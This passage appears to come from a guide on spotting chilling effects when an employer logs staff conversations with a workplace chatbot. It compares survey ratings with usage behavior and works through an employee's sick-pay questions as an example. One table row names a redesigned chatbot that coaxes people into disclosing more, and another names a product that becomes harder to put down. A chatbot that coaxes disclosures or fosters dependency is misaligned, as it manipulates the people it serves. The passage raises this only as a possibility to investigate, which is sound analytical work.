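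The following differences between ratings and behavior are worth investigating if they are larger than the usual week-to-week variation.

| Ratings | Behavior | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steady or rising | Sensitive questions fall while ordinary ones hold steady | Fear, a solved problem or a move to another tool |
| Steady or rising | Fewer people use the product, but those who remain use it more | Frightened or dissatisfied people have left, or the product has become harder to put down |
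| Falling | Use holds steady or rises | Habit, dependency or the lack of an alternative |
| Rising | People disclose much more after a redesign | Greater trust, or a chatbot that coaxes them |

The first pattern is the most urgent if it begins just after a logging notice, a leak or news of a prosecution, and if people are asking less about subjects that could get them fired or imprisoned. If questions about illness and about printers fall equally, the cause is more likely to be a technical fault or a holiday.

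Ratings and behavior can agree even when there is a chilling effect. If employees have distrusted a chatbot since its first day, the few who use it may rate it highly, and the number of sensitive questions may stay low but constant. The company would have no earlier period, when employees asked more freely, to compare against. It could instead compare itself with a similar company that keeps no logs, or ask the whole staff what they have avoided asking the chatbot.

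An investigation should begin with both survey ratings and behavior, because each can correct a misreading of the other. Marta's 5 out of 5 would reassure her employer if it looked only at its survey. The number of questions about sick pay can also mislead on its own, because the employer might blame the logs for a drop that began when the personnel department put the rules on a notice board. Asking employees where they last looked up their sick pay would help show whether the logs or the notice board explained the drop. If many had never found out about their sick pay, the company could test storing the logs for less time in half its offices.
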